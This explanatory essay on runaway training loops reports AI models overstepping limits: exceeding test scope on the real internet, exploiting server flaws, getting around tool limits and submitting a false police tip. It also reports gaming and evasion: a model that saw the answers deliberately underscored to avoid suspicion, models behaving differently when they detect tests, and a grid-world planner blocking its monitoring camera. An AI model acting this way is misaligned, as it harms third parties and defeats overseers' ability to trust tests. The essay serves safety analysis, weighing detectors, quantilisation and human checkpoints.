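In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access, which was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the Institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. The Institute was also unsure when the model understood that its actions were real.

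Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

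One incident disclosed that autumn involved a set-up rather like a proposer and solver, but on real webpages. As Fortune reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

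Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Training could encourage this if it rewards finished tasks and the restrictions in its simulated environments have no real purpose. This explanation is plausible, but the incidents don't establish it. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

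### Telling a simulation from reality

A Go program receives the same kind of input in a practice game as in a championship match, so it cannot tell them apart. A language model using a computer can read dates, file names and web addresses, any of which may suggest that a situation is artificial. If it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, test results may not predict what it will do elsewhere.

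Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 1% of them. If its successor behaves no better in the real world but recognises 99% of tests, the figure will fall to 0.1%, which looks like a tenfold improvement. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

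Mistaking the real world for a simulation is also dangerous. Mythos 5 believed the real internet was simulated, so it no longer had a reason to hold back. If a model behaves well only when it thinks its actions have consequences, it becomes unsafe when it wrongly concludes that they have none.

Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Simon Willison, leaves out the full results of one set of tests involving extreme situations. In all three scenarios, the model had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations of that kind.

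Højmark and colleagues met the same difficulty when a prompt stated what the grader would reward. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote code in the users' style. This is one reason their main experiment taught the models about the grader through training documents, so that the prompt contained no statement about the grader that a model could recognise as a test.

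Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but it can miss things. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. The test found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled attempts, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so awareness alone doesn't make a test worthless. Researchers can check whether awareness affects behaviour by altering the internal activity associated with the grader. When Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so that activity had been influencing its behaviour.

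A model can also hide misconduct by scoring worse. In another case that Højmark and colleagues cite, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A tester who looked only at the score would have had no reason to suspect that the model had seen the answers.

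## Could training inside a simulation run away?

Testers can miss what a model has learned even when they examine it carefully, and a training loop that runs by itself gives them more to miss. The argument that such a loop could run away has four premises:

1. A training loop can run without human data, and faster than people can follow.
2. Strong optimisation finds the errors in its score or in its simulated world.
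3. The learner can change faster than its designers can check it.
4. What it learns matters outside the simulation.

The most serious version of the worry depends on all four premises: the system is capable, it has learned the wrong thing, nobody has caught this, and the system can affect the world. Some other versions depend on only some of these premises.

### Three days of Go

AlphaGo Zero, which trained by self-play for three days, is the clearest case of a training loop that used no human data and was not limited to human speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, had already debated whether one AI system could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, an event they nicknamed "foom". In October 2017 they argued over whether AlphaGo Zero was evidence that it could.

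Yudkowsky gives his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. As he understood Hanson, any one system would be held back by its need for accumulated knowledge about each subject and for specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries and played better without it. It was also simpler than its predecessors, and one laboratory had built it.

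Yudkowsky was also struck by how quickly Go programs improved. In about two years, they went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them. His own case for foom had relied mostly on AI improving its own design, which AlphaGo Zero did not do. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. Hanson could therefore still argue that the real world contains many facts that are slow to learn. But people had needed centuries to learn Go even though none of the information about the game was hidden from them. Yudkowsky thought it would be dangerous to assume that a shortage of facts would hold back a system that learned so much faster than people.

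Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. Broad software usually combines so many tools that managing the combination is most of the difficulty, so he thought the simplicity of one narrow program was little evidence of whether a broad one could be simple.

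Hanson also compared firms with nations. A single invention can transform one firm's product, but a nation's output depends on so many inventions that no single one matters much. He thought that an AI with the abilities of a whole economy would develop more like a nation. He asked anyone who considered AI an exception to show this with data on software projects. He thought the chance of foom was not zero, but that the idea got more attention than it deserved.

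AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are strong evidence that a finished program can learn quickly. But they can't show how fast research would go without people, because people did the research, improving Go programs over two years with what they already knew about neural networks and search.

Later systems have given each side some support. Nearly the same method later mastered chess and shogi, and MuZero learned to play without being given the rules. A single language model can now write essays, write software and prove theorems, which fits poorly with the idea that every subject needs its own specialised parts. Hanson's 2017 estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress also now looks far too long.

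However, language models got their breadth from vast amounts of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use. Absolute Zero, which invented its own programming exercises, started from a model already trained on such writing. The programs for poker, StarCraft and Stratego each needed their own additions, and OpenAI's researchers kept changing their Dota 2 program during training. These examples support Hanson's view that breadth takes a lot of detailed work.

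### AI that helps to build AI

AlphaGo Zero could not test the part of Yudkowsky's case about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors. Self-play changes a program's weights but leaves the training method as people wrote it, while recursive self-improvement can change the method too.

Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while humans remained involved.

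*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives figures that help explain how both findings can be true. By September, AI had produced 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind. But only 11.9% of requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, researchers had to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite core parts themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that AI wrote 80% to 90% of their code, so no company was far ahead on this measure.

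Huxiu also applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If writing code takes 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for training runs and decide what to try next. If AI sped up 90% of the project tenfold, the project would go more than five times as fast. A small overall speed-up today therefore doesn't rule out a large one once AI can do most of the remaining work.

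A few weeks after the October report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement loop runs on its own, and said people would keep overseeing it.

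The report and the interview don't necessarily conflict. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without raising the overall pace of progress, if advances are also getting harder to find. The pace may also have changed during the autumn, but four releases in five weeks don't prove it, because a company can choose when to release models it already has. The best evidence would be an estimate of how long the same advances would have taken without AI.

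### Where a score stops working

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, errors included. This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write G for the true goal and M for the measure that stands in for it, also known as a proxy. In their simplest case, the measure is the goal plus random noise:

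M = G + noise

Suppose the worth of different policies follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so does the noise in their scores. On average, half of a policy's score then comes from its worth and half from luck. The highest-scoring of 10 policies will score about 2.2 and be worth about 1.1. The best of 1,000 will score about 4.6 and be worth 2.3, and the best of a million will score about 6.9 and be worth 3.4. As the search gets larger, the top score overstates the policy's worth by more, but the search still finds better policies.

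A worse failure can occur when the search goes beyond the range where the designers checked the measure. Suppose a delivery robot moving at speed x earns 10x points an hour but loses x²/2 points an hour to breakages, so its true worth is G = 10x − x²/2. The designers try speeds of 1 and 2, find that the robot is worth about 9 points per unit of speed, and use M = 9x as the reward.

| Speed | Reward | True worth |
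|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 45 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 50 |
| 20 | 180 | 0 |
| 25 | 225 | −62.5 |

If a learner can't go faster than 5, the designers see no problem, because a higher reward still means a more useful robot. Past a speed of 10, each increase in the reward makes the robot less useful, and past 20 the robot does more harm than good. Breakages reduced its usefulness from the start, but too little at low speeds for the designers to notice.

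Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may work well until the wind exceeds its design limit, and then read too low.

The kind of error matters too. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors cause only the milder problem. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in true worth, the top-scoring options tend to have lower true worth as their scores rise. Simulator bugs may well produce such errors. Most actions trigger no bug, but the few that do can raise the score more than any amount of skill, as Karl Sims's jumping creatures showed.

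Changing a measure directly can also break its connection to the goal, as when a teacher raises students' test scores by altering the marks. Another agent may also corrupt the measure deliberately. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that these failures tend to appear at different levels of optimisation, with those caused by noise appearing first and deliberate manipulation last. If so, a developer who has fixed the early failures may still face the later ones.

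In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) suspected that self-play is especially likely to reinforce a system's mistakes, because a system with a wrong model of its situation also generates the feedback it learns from. The language models that trained on their own most common answers, including the wrong ones, fit this pattern. But optimisation can only exploit errors that exist, so more training won't make a chess program prefer losing if it has the right rules and earns its reward only by winning.

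### When more capable learners do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable learners do more harm when the reward is wrong. They chose four simulated tasks, defined a true reward for each, and wrote nine imperfect substitutes. They trained agents on the substitutes, using networks of different sizes. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many adjustable weights as the smallest, depending on the task.

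| Task | True goal | Substitutes tested | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling cars in traffic | Short journeys with little acceleration | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting Covid restrictions | Low health, economic and political costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Playing the video game Riverraid | A high score with smooth movement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Low expected cost to the patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

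In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a motorway from a side road. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the networks were rewarded for a high average speed instead. Smaller networks merged their cars by slightly slowing the traffic. Larger ones stopped their cars on the side road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the stuck cars also raised the average journey time.

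Making an agent more capable in other ways could have the same effect. Agents with finer control over a car's acceleration earned about the same substitute reward but a lower true one. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did. When the substitute reward put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose with it at first and then fell. Some Riverraid agents also exploited a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without shooting.

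Pan and colleagues checked whether they had chosen poor substitutes for the true rewards. In most cases, the substitute and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, even in trained agents whose true reward had fallen. A designer who checked this correlation would probably have approved the substitute. The correlation was negative only for the merging task that replaced journey time with speed.

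The experiment can't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers wrote the faulty rewards on purpose. Their "true" rewards are also open to dispute. In the Covid task, the larger network introduced restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its true reward fell because that reward counted the political damage from restricting people before they could see a reason for it. Some people would prefer the larger network's policy.

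The researchers also found the abrupt changes by comparing separately trained networks of different sizes, not by watching a single network suddenly switch strategies. A developer could test each larger network before using it, so this result does not by itself show that changes happen too fast to check, but it does show that tests on smaller networks may give no warning. Changes during a single run are a more direct threat, and the Riverraid agents showed that longer training can reverse an early improvement.

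Tests on language models may also miss the problem because it rarely shows up as a collapse in performance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a high reward usually goes with better answers early in training. When that connection later breaks, the model rarely fails completely and instead learns to look good to whoever or whatever evaluates it.

### How well did automatic detectors work?

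Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They gave a detector one trusted policy that people had found acceptable, usually from a small or medium-sized network. The detector measured how differently another policy acted in the same situations and flagged large differences as suspicious.

The table gives the chance that a detector rated a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. One detector used the average difference from the trusted policy over time, and the other used the range of those differences.

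| Faulty reward | Policies tested | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong balance between goals | 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the side road | 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Motorway bottleneck, wrong balance between goals | 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Covid, political cost ignored | 13 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

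Each detector did well on some tasks and little better than chance on another. A third detector, which measured the average difference differently, scored 45.2% on the Covid task. A developer could combine several detectors, but would have to choose an alarm threshold without knowing which kind of failure to expect. The samples were also small.

A policy can also differ from the trusted one because it is better. A detector of this kind would probably have flagged AlphaGo's surprising Move 37. Developers could penalise a learner for setting off the detector, but Pan and colleagues warn that the learner would then also be optimising against the detector and might find its errors.

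### Harmful plans that a learner has never tried

Some checks rely on watching a learner and stepping in when it begins to misbehave. They work best if the learner has to try a harmful strategy many times before adopting it, but a program that plans can adopt one without those repeated trials.

*AI Risk Demos*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, explains this using a small grid world that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. A program earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera watches the bottom row and ends the game after one block goes in. The program can earn more by pushing one block in front of the camera, then several others into the hole.

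A simple learner took perhaps 100,000 attempts to find this strategy by trial and error. It had no model of the grid, so it first had to block the camera by accident and then do it many more times. Someone watching would have had plenty of time to notice. A planner with a model of the grid could search through possible moves, find that blocking the camera leads to a higher reward, and do it on its first attempt.

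The change could also be sudden. According to *AI Risk Demos*, a planner might usually choose a harmless plan when it examines 1,000 possibilities and the harmful one when it examines 10,000. A better model could have the same effect. Blocking the camera seems to gain nothing if the model leaves out the camera's role in ending the game, but once the model includes that role, the same search finds the plan to block it.

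More search can take a planner from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, even if its reward and the flaws it could exploit stay the same. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a flaw and always gets the highest score, so a planner that finds it will choose it. A planner that examines 10 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The chance rises to about 10% with 1,000 plans, 63% with 10,000, and over 99.9% with 100,000.

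Whether the plan works depends on whether the model is right. The Doom controller's trick failed in the real game, but blocking the camera works in the grid world. With a more accurate model, the search therefore finds fewer plans that rely on flaws that exist only in the model, but any harmful plan it does find is more likely to succeed.

Engineers can inspect a program's planning, since the program can record the moves it considered before it acts. This is useful in a small grid, but inspection would be harder with MuZero, which searches through hidden states instead of recognisable positions.

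### What gets out of the simulation

The fourth premise holds only if there is a channel out of the simulation. People have already opened such channels, deliberately with the racing drones and accidentally with the Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems.

Software is the easiest route out of a simulation, because a language model can use the same commands there and on real systems. AI-written code at the leading laboratories is another route, since it can affect how the next model trains even if the current one never leaves the company. The substantial human involvement that 88.1% of merge requests needed is therefore a safeguard as well as a cause of delay.

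### What could stop a loop from running away?

The most basic limit is computing power. As a Huxiu essay notes, training a large model takes months and gigawatts of electricity, and new chips and data centres take years to arrive. The essay also predicts diminishing returns. Once researchers have found the easy improvements, even steady progress may require exponentially more experiments, so AI's self-improvement would speed up at first and then level off.

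These limits are real, but they don't determine the level at which progress will slow. AlphaGo Zero also had limited computing power, and it surpassed every human player before its progress slowed. The amount of computing a task needs can also fall quickly. Ataraxos, for example, played Stratego better than DeepNash at less than a hundredth of the cost. Better methods may therefore overcome today's limits, though they can't remove every delay.

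Simulators also limit what a training loop can learn. If rewards can arrive after many steps, a world model has to be extremely accurate to guarantee that the policy that scores best in it isn't much worse in reality. This is a serious obstacle for a robot that handles soft objects. It is a much smaller one for a program that practises on computer code or formal proofs, because the checker used in training also judges the final result. If there is a runaway loop, it is therefore more likely to begin in software or mathematics than in robotics.

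Huxiu argues that AI research lacks a reliable checker because no program can reliably tell whether a scientific idea is a breakthrough or how to weigh competing values. If AI had to judge its own progress by a substitute measure, it might learn to exploit the measure while its real ability got worse. This is a good objection to a fully automatic loop. But some results in AI research are easy to measure, such as how well a new design predicts text, even if each test takes an expensive training run. AI could therefore greatly speed up part of the research while people continued to judge the rest.

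Another objection is that flawed training loops tend to break down. Language models that train on bad tasks or on their own mistakes often get worse or stop learning, and a model that can no longer program is unlikely to be dangerous. But this protects people only when the flaw damages the learner's general ability. The CoinRun agent kept its skills while it ran past the coin, and so did the larger traffic networks that blocked the side road. Such a flaw can last because nothing in training corrects it.

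Yudkowsky anticipated the remaining objection, that mastering a closed game does not supply facts about the world, any more than Cowsik and colleagues' invented sequences did. Pretraining on human text supplies facts that people have already written down, and a model with internet access can look up more. New facts are harder to get. If an experiment takes six months, a faster learner can choose a better experiment, but it still has to wait six months for the result. Simulation helps only when enough is already known about the subject to simulate it well.

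These objections make it unlikely that self-play alone could sustain an unlimited loop. They apply less strongly to a loop that combines self-play with human text, real software and some human help, which is closer to what the leading laboratories now run.

### What has been observed, and what could catch it?

All three senses of "runaway" have some evidence behind them, but in each case the most alarming version is still an extrapolation.

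| Sense of "runaway" | Observed | Extrapolation | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rises faster than anyone tests it | In games with exact rules | The same speed across most kinds of work | Stop at fixed points and test before continuing |
| A flaw grows with more optimisation | In games, simulators, world models and language models | A very capable system that hides the flaw or resists correction | Measure the true goal separately; limit how hard the learner optimises |
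| Behaviour has effects outside | In tests of language models with real internet access | Large-scale harm from a loop that runs by itself | Block outside connections and limit permissions |

The main question about rising ability is how far training can go between tests. AlphaGo Zero played about 68,000 games an hour, so even hourly tests would have left a lot of play unexamined. Developers can limit the amount of training between tests instead of the time. The tests also need opponents trained to find weaknesses, because ordinary matches did not reveal the weaknesses in KataGo.

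Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar pause for recursive self-improvement. According to Huxiu, he asked the US Congress on 30 November 2026 to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a breakthrough model before using it to develop the next one. This would restore a human step to the process, but it would help only if the company or an outside tester used the time to find problems.

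The most direct way to check for a growing flaw is to measure what the designers really want on data the learner never trains on, as Ha and Schmidhuber did with the real Doom game. When that is too slow or dangerous, developers can try to make the learner more cautious. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes weakening training updates wherever the reward is likely to be wrong, although a reward can also be wrong where the system's estimated uncertainty is low.

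Another option is to optimise less hard. *Embedded Agency* describes quantilisation, in which a program starts with a set of actions that people trust on average and picks one at random from the top-scoring fraction f. If the average error across the set is at most c, the program will overestimate the value of its choice by at most c/f on average, since in the worst case all the error lies in the fraction it picks from. With an average error of 0.1 points, choosing from the top 10% limits the expected overestimate to 1 point, and choosing from the top 1% limits it to 10.

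Developers may be tempted to have the program choose from a smaller fraction of actions, because this appears to improve performance until the program picks something disastrous. They also need a trusted set of actions to start with, which they may not have for a new task. A program that improves its own design would have no special reason to keep the restriction.

Developers may not be able to predict when a reward will fail by extending the trend from smaller models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured such trends in models that were not capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that the trends may break down in models that are.

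Developers can reduce the risk of effects outside the simulation without knowing what the learner is optimising for or how capable it is. They can test whether the internet is reachable from inside the training environment, and keep passwords and access to real systems out of that environment. In the incidents that Anthropic traced to a configuration mistake, such a test could have found the open connection before any model used it.
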